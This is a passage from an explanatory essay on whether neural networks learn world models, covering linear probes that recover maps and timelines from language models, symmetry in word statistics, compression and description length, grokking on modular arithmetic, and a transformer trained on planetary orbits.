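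The method also works for fictional landscapes, as a 2012 study showed by recovering the layout of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*. However, in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2021) experimentally controlled which words occurred together and showed that standard word-statistics methods can reproduce a map from only some patterns of co-occurrence.

The first comparison with neural language models found no consistent advantage for them over Word2Vec, an older method that produces static word embeddings. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) used linear probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Word2Vec. Average errors ranged from about 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, often small enough to identify the continent but little more. The Word2Vec probe's error was 50 per cent lower than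 that of a probe fitted on scrambled coordinates. The equivalent reduction was 56 per cent for the larger BERT model and 36 per cent for GPT-2.

Liétard and colleagues thought that co-occurrence could explain even these limited successes. People mention neighbouring cities together because a bridge connects them, as with Copenhagen and Malmö, or because they share a municipality or have suffered the same natural disaster. Hundreds of thousands of such associations might add up to a fairly detailed map. Gurnee and Tegmark later attributed the poor results to model size, since larger models did better than smaller ones of the same type. Llama-2-70B has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the 2021 comparison.

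Some specialists in language technology were less surprised by the Llama-2 maps than the public was. In the newsletter post *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, Ruder recalled that static embeddings could already solve analogies such as Paris − France + Italy = Rome. He argued that researchers needed to compare the new models with older ones before concluding that the new ones represented space any better.

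Similar findings continue to appear without that comparison. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used commercial models' embeddings of whole texts, including State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. They subtracted the embeddings of some late speeches from those of some early ones to get a direction, and found that the other speeches lined up along it in roughly chronological order. This is a neat way to find a timeline without training a probe. But presidents talk about the wars and crises of their own time, so a method based on word counts might well find the same order.

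### The same places without a network

Barenholtz made the missing comparison for two of the six lists, world places and historical figures. He represented each name by the average of its words' static embeddings, so no network processed the names and word order made no difference. He otherwise followed the original procedure.

Probes on three sets of static embeddings reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year a person died. To see what the probes might be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose embeddings are most similar to those of places in the east or west. He found words that correlate with longitude even though they contain no coordinates. British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred" were closer to eastern places, while "ucla" and "purdue", the names of American universities, were closer to western ones.

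Averaging the words of a name gives two towns called Springfield the same embedding, and it blends each person with everyone who shares part of their name. Barenholtz therefore also tested embeddings for individual Wikipedia articles, which depend on the words around links to each article and on the articles it is linked with. These embeddings are also static, but each belongs to one identified place or person. They reached an R² of 0.79 for places and 0.80 for years of death.

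The table compares several of his results for the places that have such an embedding. Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B are language models. The fourth column shows how well the predictions order places within the same country, with 1 for a perfect correlation and 0 for none.

| Representation | R² for latitude | R² for longitude | Correlation within countries (latitude, longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
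| Static embeddings of words (fastText) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.12, 0.08 | 3,038 km |
| Static embeddings of identified places | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.25, 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.21, 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.36, 0.24 | 758 km |

Static embeddings of identified places have nearly the same R² as Pythia-2.8B, and on years of death they come close to Llama-2-7B. But their median error (last column) is more than twice Pythia-2.8B's and more than three times Llama-2-7B's, which is a reason not to treat them as equivalent. R² is calculated from squared errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can hide a large improvement in all the others.

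Barenholtz argues that most of the language models' advantage comes from getting the country right. When he replaced each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, which discards all detail within the country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. For historical figures, the equivalent group is the century, and no representation ordered deaths within a century to any useful extent.

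One of his checks suggests that Llama-2-7B contains more detail than this. He removed from its activations everything that a list of countries could predict, then fitted a new probe to what was left. The overall R² fell to almost nothing, as expected, but the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The original probe had to fit the whole world at once and apparently missed much of the local geography. Some of this detail overlaps with the static embeddings, but most of it remained when he removed them as well. So the country-only predictor shows that a high R² is weak evidence for a map, but not that Llama-2-7B has only a list of countries.

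Barenholtz also left out whole continents, a harder test than leaving out countries because the missing places have fewer neighbours in the data. Every representation, including Llama-2-7B's, did worse than guessing the average position, so R² was negative. With the Americas left out, the median error in longitude for Llama-2-7B was about 150 degrees, so the probe typically put American places on the wrong side of the globe.

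The straight scale that Davis criticised could make the probe fail on longitude even if the network stored perfect positions on a globe. But latitude doesn't have this problem, and the predictions for latitude also did worse than the average. If the network had one coordinate system with north always in the same direction, a probe fitted on four continents should have worked much better on the fifth. Whatever arrangement Llama-2-7B has, a linear probe can't learn to read it in one part of the world and then read it everywhere else.

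Probes generalized a little better on timelines. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and left each period out of the training data in turn. On the omitted periods, the probe had an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B, while the R² for static embeddings was below zero. But for people who died before 1151, the median error with Llama-2-7B was about 500 years.

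Barenholtz claims that accurate probes, even on held-out items, don't by themselves distinguish a representation of the world from word associations. He doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. Their advantage over static embeddings could come from a better record of the same word associations or from something different in kind, and he says his comparisons can't fully separate the two. The comparison also favors the static embeddings of identified places, because each is already tied to a particular place, whereas a language model has to work out the place from its name. Those embeddings and the lists of places both come from Wikipedia. The largest model he probed was Llama-2-7B, which has a tenth of the parameters of Llama-2-70B and is far smaller than current models. Comparing representations also doesn't show whether a network uses the information a probe can read.

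### Twelve months in a circle

The comparison shows that word statistics contain a rough map but not why they do. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the maps mathematically. They start from how often two words occur near each other, compared with how often chance would bring them together:

M(i, j) ≈ log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

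Here P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of each word. M is positive for words that appear together more often than chance would predict, such as "December" and "January", and negative for words that appear together less often. Methods such as Word2Vec in effect compress the table of these values and keep its strongest patterns.

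The main assumption is that M depends only on distance. January and February should occur together about as often, relative to chance, as November and December, because both pairs are one month apart. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, since moving every month forward by one leaves M unchanged.

To see what follows, number the months from 0 to 11 and write c(d) for the value of M between two months d apart. A pattern in the table, or eigenvector, is a list of twelve numbers that the table only rescales. Multiplying the table by the list gives the same list times some factor λ. The list cos(30° × m), which goes through one full wave in a year, is such a pattern. In row m, the multiplication gives

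Σ c(d) cos(30°(m + d)) = cos(30°m) Σ c(d) cos(30°d) − sin(30°m) Σ c(d) sin(30°d)

where the sums run over d from 0 to 11. The last sum is zero because a step of d months forward has the same association as a step of d months back, while the sine changes sign. What remains is the original wave times a constant:

λ₁ = Σ c(d) cos(30°d)

The wave sin(30° × m) has the same λ₁, by the same argument. Each month therefore gets a pair of coordinates,

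√(λ₁/6) × (cos(30°m), sin(30°m))

and these twelve points lie on a circle, 30 degrees apart and in calendar order. Nobody has to put a circle into the method. It follows from the symmetry of the table.

Other, faster waves go through two, three or more cycles in a year. The strength of each wave depends on c. Suppose the association between months starts at 1 and halves with each month of separation. Then the yearly wave has a λ of 1.98, the half-yearly wave 0.98, and the wave with three cycles 0.61. Because the yearly wave is the strongest, a plot of the two strongest patterns shows a circle, and the faster waves add ripples in other dimensions. Karkada and colleagues found that associations in Wikipedia fall off roughly exponentially with separation in time, and that the predicted shapes match those in word embeddings and language models. Other research has found that language models can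 use such circles for arithmetic on months.

Historical years don't wrap round, so they form an open curve instead of a circle. The same waves explain why a linear probe can read dates from this curve. Enough waves of different frequencies can add up to a straight line, and the probe computes a weighted sum of waves. With r patterns available, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's observation that when they restricted their probes to the strongest patterns in the activations, the order of the places emerged well before their exact positions.

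Places don't lie on a regular grid, so they are harder to treat exactly. For the 48 contiguous American states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres and calculated the resulting patterns numerically. The strongest vary slowly across the country, and the patterns in static embeddings, text-embedding models and language models looked much the same.

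They also removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from the table, and the circle survived. They attribute this to the many other words whose use depends on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" more often with August, so the months' relations to such words are enough to put them in order. They left "May" out of the plot because it is also an ordinary verb. A list of number words, which have no season, didn't restore the circle. The arrangement therefore doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months together, which makes it much more robust than Marcus's examples about Dallas and Austin might suggest.

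The proofs apply only to word embeddings. A language model also adapts its activations to context, and when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues have no theory of this process, but they show that text with the right symmetry is enough to produce a map that a linear probe can read. Finding such a map therefore isn't evidence that the network has done anything more sophisticated.

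### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. The paper first repeats the calculation for the months of the year, using a small sample of Wikipedia. The typical step from one month to the next was 31 degrees, close to the predicted 30.

Their second case is music. Musicians can transpose the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords, up or down, or invert them, which exchanges major and minor. If these changes don't affect how often chords occur together, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor. In 371 Bach chorales, the symmetry accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the table of co-occurrences. The strongest pattern was the circle of fifths, in which C lies next to G and F, and the chords' positions matched the prediction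 almost perfectly.

The third case is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that several language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed their data from Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. They found the sphere and also finer patterns that the theory predicts, the spherical equivalent of the months' faster waves. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true directions in the sky, the model's sphere scored 0.92, while shuffling the objects gave 0.12.

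Storan and colleagues then looked for the same sphere in text. A general sample of 17 million tokens from Wikipedia showed no relation between co-occurrence and position in the sky, presumably because names such as Orion and Leo usually mean something else there. Four guides for stargazers, totalling 131,000 tokens, gave a rough sphere that scored 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. They had picked these four from 24 astronomy books because their word statistics followed the sky, so finding some sphere in them is not very surprising. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would produce a sphere as accurate as Mistral's. A large model could plausibly have read that much, although nobody has checked.

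The theory covers only families of words with such a symmetry, and most words don't belong to one. It also hasn't been proved to apply to language models, though the observed match suggests that it does.

### Whether the symmetry comes from the world

Text has these symmetries because the world does. December and January occur together because they are next to each other in the calendar and, in much of the world, both are cold. Neighbouring cities appear in the same news because they share roads, rivers and governments. A system that learns which words go together is therefore learning about the world, so it is a mistake to dismiss what it learns as "mere co-occurrence".

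Karkada and colleagues partly support this reply. They explain the circle's robustness by a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects thousands of words and is a real feature of the world. Models trained on different languages sometimes have similar internal geometry, and Liétard and colleagues suggest this may be because people use every language to talk about the same world.

The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks a network can learn word statistics or facts about the world, but not both. If the positions of cities shape what people write, a network can learn those positions from the writing, and it doesn't much matter that the information came from word co-occurrence. Barenholtz's static embeddings also contain real geography, though less of it.

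But text reflects the world only as far as writers describe it. The Wikipedia sample shows no trace of the sky's geometry. Even in the stargazing guides, the sphere reflects directions as seen from Earth, so two stars that look close together may be hundreds of light years apart. Bach's chords follow the conventions of tonal music, and Tolkien invented Middle-earth. A symmetrical arrangement shows that the text describes something in an orderly way, but what it describes may not be the physical world as it is.

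The theory requires only distance, even where the text follows the world closely. Each seasonal word must peak at some time of year, but the reason for the peak doesn't matter. The Earth has seasons because its axis is tilted, so July is winter in Sydney and summer in London. On a planet with an upright axis and a very elongated orbit, the whole globe would have winter at the same time, when the planet was far from its sun. People there would also write about skiing in some months and beaches in others, and their months would form the same circle. A model therefore couldn't use the circle alone to determine whether Sydney and London have winter together.

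## Compression: when a table is cheaper than a rule

Word statistics alone can produce a map, so evidence that a model has learned a law has to come from something else. One candidate is how much space the knowledge takes up in the model, because a law should take far less space to store than all the answers it yields.

The usual unit of room is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits, so picking one of 1,000 takes about ten. In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed comparing hypotheses by their description length. The best hypothesis H for some data D is the one that minimises

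L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to state the data to someone who already knows the hypothesis. These bits cover whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained.

Suppose someone times falls of up to ten seconds and records each height to the nearest centimetre. There are 49,000 possible heights, so a table needs about 15.6 bits per fall. Galileo's law, h = 4.9t², predicts the height from the time. If the measurements scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, recording each error takes about 3.6 bits. We can allow 100 bits for the formula itself.

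| Number of falls | Bits for a table | Bits for the law and its errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78 | 118 |
| 9 | 140 | 133 |
| 1,000 | 15,600 | 3,700 |

For up to eight falls, the table takes fewer bits. The crossover would move if the formula took more or fewer bits, but with enough falls the law always gives the shorter description, because the formula's length doesn't grow with the number of falls.

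### Lewis's best system

David Lewis's account of laws in *Counterfactuals* (1973) involves a similar trade-off. True statements about the universe can be organised into many deductive systems, which differ in simplicity and in strength, or informativeness. A system that lists every fact is as strong as possible but extremely complicated, while one that contains only logical truths is simple but uninformative. The laws are the generalisations in the system that best balances simplicity and strength. "Copper conducts electricity" belongs in the best system because it is short and covers an enormous number of cases, whereas a statement about the coins in Goodman's pocket covers only a few.

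The position of Lagos supplies about as many bits as it costs, and it doesn't make the description of anything else much shorter.

Lewis never specified how to weigh simplicity against strength, whereas description length measures both in bits. He also allowed only true statements, while Rissanen's method allows a rule with small errors if the errors take few bits to state.

Both approaches depend on the language of the description. Someone could invent a predicate F that applies to exactly the things in the actual world and to nothing in any other possible world. "Everything is F" would then be very short and imply every truth. Lewis later replied that the basic terms must stand for natural properties, such as mass and charge. Description length has only a partial remedy. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most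 a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for large datasets but can decide the result for small ones.

### What the places cost

The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, and a circle with a radius of 100 kilometres covers about 31,400. The surface therefore has room for roughly 16,200 distinguishable positions, and specifying one takes 14 bits. Storing the positions of all 39,585 places on Gurnee and Tegmark's world list takes about 550,000 bits, or 69 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph.

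How much of a network this would fill depends on how much a network can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so a model had to store about 47 bits per person, besides the name. Only the city where a person worked could be inferred, because it followed from the employer. A model could therefore store one city for each of the 263 employers instead of one for each person.

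Allen-Zhu and Li calculated from the models' accuracy that the models stored about 2 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). This required each fact to appear 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, the models stored 1 bit per parameter, and one-twentieth of that when seven-eighths of the training text was also junk. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random data to estimate 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) estimated 0.785 bits per parameter for much smaller networks.

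| Basis of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Parameters for 39,585 places | Share of a 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 154,000 | 0.002% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 appearances | 2 | 277,000 | 0.004% |
| Song and Ye | 0.785 | 706,000 | 0.01% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 appearances among junk | 0.05 | 11 million | 0.16% |

The places take little capacity to store on every estimate, although a network must also store all the other facts in the training text. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to replace the list with a rule, and no rule would replace most of it anyway. General tendencies help a little. Knowing that a place is on land saves nearly two bits, and knowing its country can save much more, since locating a town within France to the same precision takes only about four bits. Storing a place's country also helps a network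 predict text in many other ways, which fits Barenholtz's finding that countries account for most of the probes' success.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) presents evidence that better training methods affect facts and skills differently. Other researchers have estimated that the model size needed for a given score on standard benchmarks halves about every three and a half months. Li tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, that nobody can answer by reasoning. Across 93 models of known size, the logarithm of the parameter count accounted for 91 per cent of the variance in scores. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. Storing a university's founding year still takes about nine bits, even when the range is already narrowed to 1500–2025.

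Llama-2's maps also depend on model size. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for New York City scored 0.219 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.359 on the largest. We would expect this difference if the larger model had stored more obscure places, but it is weak evidence on its own because the larger model is also better at most other things.

### What a map saves

The positions themselves hardly compress, but they are a compressed form of the distances between places. Distances on the Earth's surface go up to about 20,000 kilometres, so stating one to within 100 kilometres takes about 6.6 bits. A table of distances for all 783 million pairs would take 5.2 billion bits, more than 9,000 times as much as the map. At 2 bits per parameter, it would fill over a third of a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding a city would take 14 bits on the map and about 263,000 in the table.

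Training a network to reproduce every distance would therefore strongly favor storing positions and a formula for distances on a sphere. Ordinary text mentions few of these distances, but it reflects other relations that depend on position, such as which places share a climate or appear in the same news. A map could save space on those as well.

The map and the formula together still grow with the number of places. A law of motion can save far more because the same rule produces every successive position. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) divides the coordinates of its simulated planets into 7,000 bins per axis, which gives 49 million possible positions. A planet's speed can't be determined from a single position, so a table of next positions would need an entry for each pair of successive positions, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ entries.

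Most of those combinations never occur, because planets don't jump across a solar system. But even if no planet moved more than 30 bins between observations, about 140 billion combinations would remain, and the training data has only 20 billion tokens. The table would also have to be different for each mass of star. A network that predicts such orbits accurately must have learned something more compact than a table, which could be Newton's law but might be many other things.

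### A network that replaces its table

The clearest measured case of a network moving from a table to a rule is modular addition, which is addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a 113-hour clock, which gives 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30 per cent of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

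The network soon answered the training pairs correctly but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network did the sums. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of angles proportional to a, which places the numbers around a circle. It does this at five frequencies k:

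wₖ = 2πk / 113, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

To add b, the network turns the circle further, using the identity

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

and the matching identity for the sine. It then gives each candidate answer c a score that is approximately a weighted sum over the five frequencies of

cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. For example, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998 at k = 14, but its cosine at k = 35 is −0.99, which nearly cancels the first.

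Word statistics alone can put the months of the year in a circle, but Nanda and colleagues' network also performs an operation on its circle. To check that the network depends on this operation, they removed parts of its output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five made them slightly better.

Knowing this, the researchers could follow both solutions during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, it built the circular algorithm, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped only as the network then discarded the memorised answers. A researcher who looked only at the network's answers would have thought it learned the rule suddenly.

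### Why the table loses

Lack of storage capacity doesn't explain the change. The answers to the training pairs take about 26,000 bits to store, and the network had roughly 227,000 parameters, enough to hold several such tables even by Song and Ye's low estimate.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute grokking to weight decay, a penalty on large parameters similar to the one in the linear probes. They call a circuit (a mechanism inside the network) efficient if it produces confident answers with small parameters. A memorising circuit needs larger parameters as the training data grow, because it has to accommodate each new example. A circuit that does the addition already handles new examples, so its parameters don't need to grow. As with the falling bodies, there should be an amount of training data below which the memorising circuit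 is more efficient.

Varma and colleagues tested this by taking a network that had learned addition perfectly and continuing to train it on a small subset of the pairs, with no wrong or conflicting examples added. When the subset was below a certain size, the network's accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to almost zero, so a table had replaced the correct rule. As they had predicted, this threshold did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. They also trained 200 new networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, just above their estimate of the crossover. At least six of these reached only middling accuracy, apparently because they used both circuits.

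This is strong support, since nobody had reported either effect before the theory predicted it. But the theory is incomplete, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. Having small parameters also differs from having a short description. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) comes closer to description length by measuring how far the network can be compressed. On modular multiplication, the network's complexity rose while it memorized and fell sharply as it generalized. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) found a similar fall with a different measure, although on one of its three tasks the measure rose again for a while after the network had generalized. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) presents compression as an unproven hypothesis about why transformers generalize.

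Whether a network memorises first depends on learning speed as well as capacity. Morris and colleagues observed that language models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. But Song and Ye found that some networks trained on modular division generalised immediately, despite having more than enough capacity to memorise their training data. With 113 numbers, half the pairs hold about 43,000 bits, which Song and Ye estimate a network of 55,000 parameters could store.

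They measured how long networks of each size took to learn division and how long they took to memorise the same number of random answers. Larger networks did both faster, but the speed-up was greater for memorising. Delayed generalization began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than learning division, although their prediction of that size was about 48 per cent too high. They tested only tiny networks on one kind of task. If language models behave similarly, their size would make them quick to memorise even where a rule exists.

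A short rule can also be hard to recognise. Researchers had found modular multiplication much messier than addition, because the network appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the choice of description. On a clock with a prime number of hours, every number except zero is a power of a single base, so multiplying numbers means adding exponents. With seven hours and base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Ordering the numbers by exponent leaves only a few frequencies and shows that the network is adding. Lewis faced the same problem of language, and it means that failing to find a compact rule in a network is weak evidence that there isn't one.

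The same task can also be solved by different rules. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for modular addition. The task also uses a fixed set of numbers. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on all 113 of them and tested only on new pairs, so its success shows that it replaced a table with a rule, but not that the rule would work outside the range of its data.

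### Compression without a law

Suppose we replace Galileo's law with a chain of 100 straight lines, each covering a tenth of a second. Storing the heights where the lines meet takes about 1,600 bits. The lines follow the true curve to within about 1.2 centimetres, so recording the remaining errors takes hardly more bits than before. The total for 1,000 falls is about 5,300 bits, only a third of what the table takes, although the chain contains no law of falling. If we extend the last line to 20 seconds, it gives a height of 1,465 metres, whereas the law gives 1,960.

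The law is still shorter, at 3,700 bits, but more data of the same kind hardly help a compressor find it. With a million falls, the total code lengths for the chain and the law differ by less than 2 per cent, because almost all the bits encode measurement errors. A network with millions of parameters can easily store the chain.

More varied data would make a bigger difference. If the record included falls on the Moon and Mars, the chain would need a hundred new heights for each, while the law would need one new value of g for each. Compression is therefore better evidence of a law when the same few parameters cover many different situations than when all the data come from one.

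A collection of separate heuristics can also save space. Vafa and colleagues cite studies that found these "bags of heuristics" inside models trained on arithmetic and the board game Othello. Because each heuristic covers many cases, the collection can be far smaller than a table and still contain no general rule. Vafa and colleagues' own transformer, which has 109 million parameters and was trained on orbits, must compress its data heavily, but it too could be using heuristics that work only for familiar orbits.

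## Extrapolation: predicting orbits without learning gravity

To find out whether a network's heuristics work only for familiar orbits, researchers have to test it on orbits outside the range of its training data. Suppose a network trains on planets whose stars have between half and five times the Sun's mass. A planet around a star of 2.3 solar masses may be new to the network, but many training examples resemble it, and a rule that averages the most similar ones will predict its position well. A planet around a star of ten solar masses is unlike any of the training examples. At Earth's distance it would complete an orbit in 115 days, while no planet in the training data at that distance takes less than 163. Newton's formula gives the correct 115 days, but an average of training orbits of that size can't be that short.

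The *distribution* of the training data is the range of cases it is drawn from and how often each occurs. Held-out examples usually come from the same distribution, so a high score on them shows that a network can fill the gaps between its training examples. Extrapolation means predicting cases outside that range, where the chain of straight lines fitted to the falling bodies made large errors.

Whether a case is outside the range also depends on which quantities we look at. The planet orbiting the heavy star moves at about three times Earth's speed, which is not unusual for planets very close to lighter stars. Only its combination of a wide orbit and a short year is new.

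### A transformer trained on planets

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's mass, and the planets orbited at average distances of 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is Earth's average distance from the Sun. They recorded the positions of the star and its planets either every week or every six months, and turned each coordinate into a token by sorting it into one of 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

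The transformer predicted orbits in solar systems that were not in its training data with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position. It could also generate long stretches of orbit from its own predictions.

These held-out systems came from the same ranges as the training systems, so the result shows only that the transformer can interpolate. Kepler's ellipses, Newton's law or a big collection of heuristics could each produce predictions this good.

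### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its preference among the rules that fit its data, such as "all emeralds are green" over Goodman's "all emeralds are grue". Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should prefer rules stated in Newton's terms, and that this preference should show when the network has to learn something new from very few examples. They tested this on orbits with a method called the inductive bias probe.

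1. Choose the state that the world model requires. For a star and one planet under Newton's laws, this is six numbers: two masses, two coordinates for the planet's position relative to the star, and two for its relative velocity.
2. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset the quantity to predict is a different random weighted sum of the six numbers, so it depends on the state and on nothing else.
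3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training on the new task.
4. Have all 100 copies make predictions for the same held-out inputs.
5. For each pair of inputs, measure how far apart the copies' predictions are.
6. Do the same with a simple model that receives the true state, which Vafa and colleagues call an oracle, and compare.

If D is one of the small datasets and m_D(x) is the prediction for input x from the copy fine-tuned on it, the measure for a pair of inputs is

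d(xᵢ, xⱼ) = average over D of (m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²

One copy might give two inputs the same answer by coincidence, but if all 100 copies do so after each learning a different quantity, the network is evidently treating the two inputs as the same situation. A network that extrapolates from Newton's state should therefore give similar predictions for two moments when their masses, positions and velocities are nearly the same, and different predictions when they differ. If its distances matched the oracle's, a plot of one against the other would follow a 45-degree line.

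The transformer's plot was far from that line. Its copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. Vafa and colleagues also found weak inductive biases in networks trained on the board game Othello.

This is more demanding than a linear probe because it tests whether the network relies on the state when it learns a new task, not just whether the state is readable from the activations.

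The orbit version has a weakness, however, because it measures how similar two states are, and similarity depends on the variables used to describe them. This problem doesn't arise when a system has a limited number of distinct states, because the method then only checks whether two inputs share a state, regardless of how the network encodes them. For orbits, a network could store the size, shape and orientation of a planet's ellipse, the length of its year and the planet's place along the path. These determine the planet's position and velocity, but a weighted sum of positions and velocities is a complicated function of the stored quantities. Such a network would probably do badly on the test despite having a compact and correct description of the motion. The poor result is therefore evidence that the network doesn't use Newton's variables, but much weaker evidence that it lacks a compact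 description.

### Five formulas for gravity

The next test was closer to what Newton would have been able to do. His law gives the force between a star and a planet as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the planets of our own solar system, which lies within the range of its training data. They gave it 1 per cent of the true force vectors and had it predict the rest. The predicted arrows were poor in both direction and length.

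They then looked only at the strength of the force, in 10,000 solar systems. They fine-tuned on 9,000 systems and on just two labelled moments from each of the other 1,000. From those 1,000 systems they kept the 5,000 moments whose states were most like the training examples, which should have made the task easier. To find the law behind the predictions, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search could combine the masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials. They ran it on five samples of 1,000 predictions.

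| Sample | Formula that best fitted the transformer's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance at all. As a control, Vafa and colleagues used a very simple method that receives the true state and predicts each force from the two most similar labelled cases. It knows no physics, but symbolic regression recovered Newton's formula from its predictions in all five samples. The labelled examples were therefore sufficient for a learner that described the situation in the right terms. (Three general-purpose language models also made mostly poor force predictions in a smaller trial.)

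Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. I'm cautious about this conclusion because one fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the five samples, called galaxies in the paper, were random draws from the same test data. Whatever rule the network followed should therefore have been the same in each. The formulas more likely differ because the predictions follow no short formula, so the search settled on a different poor fit each time. This still counts against a learned law of gravity, but it isn't evidence that the network contains five laws.

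A different objection concerns the planet's mass. Dividing the force by the planet's own mass m₁ gives its acceleration:

a = G m₂ / r²

A planet's mass cancels out of its equation of motion, so a heavy planet and a light one follow the same path around the same star. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on one another, and the stars hardly move. The recorded positions therefore contain almost no information about a planet's mass, which varied by a factor of 10,000 in the simulations. The transformer could infer the mass only from the two labelled forces in each test system, while the control received it directly. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) makes its planetary comparisons fairer by giving matched models the same velocities and masses.

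This objection can't explain all the results. For the force vectors in our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled each planet's forces so that the largest had a length of one. This removes the planet's mass from the problem, but the predictions were still poor. They also trained a new transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with more similar masses, recorded relative to their common centre of mass. The motion in this data reveals both masses, because the heavier body stays closer to the centre and the orbital period depends on their total mass. The inductive bias was still weak, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁ / e^r.

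### A poor map of the solar system

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in how the transformer receives positions. Each of the 7,000 bins has its own token, and each token starts training with a random list of numbers. At first, the lists for 1.00 AU and 1.02 AU are no more alike than the lists for 1 AU and 40 AU. The network has to learn from the orbits which bins are neighbours.

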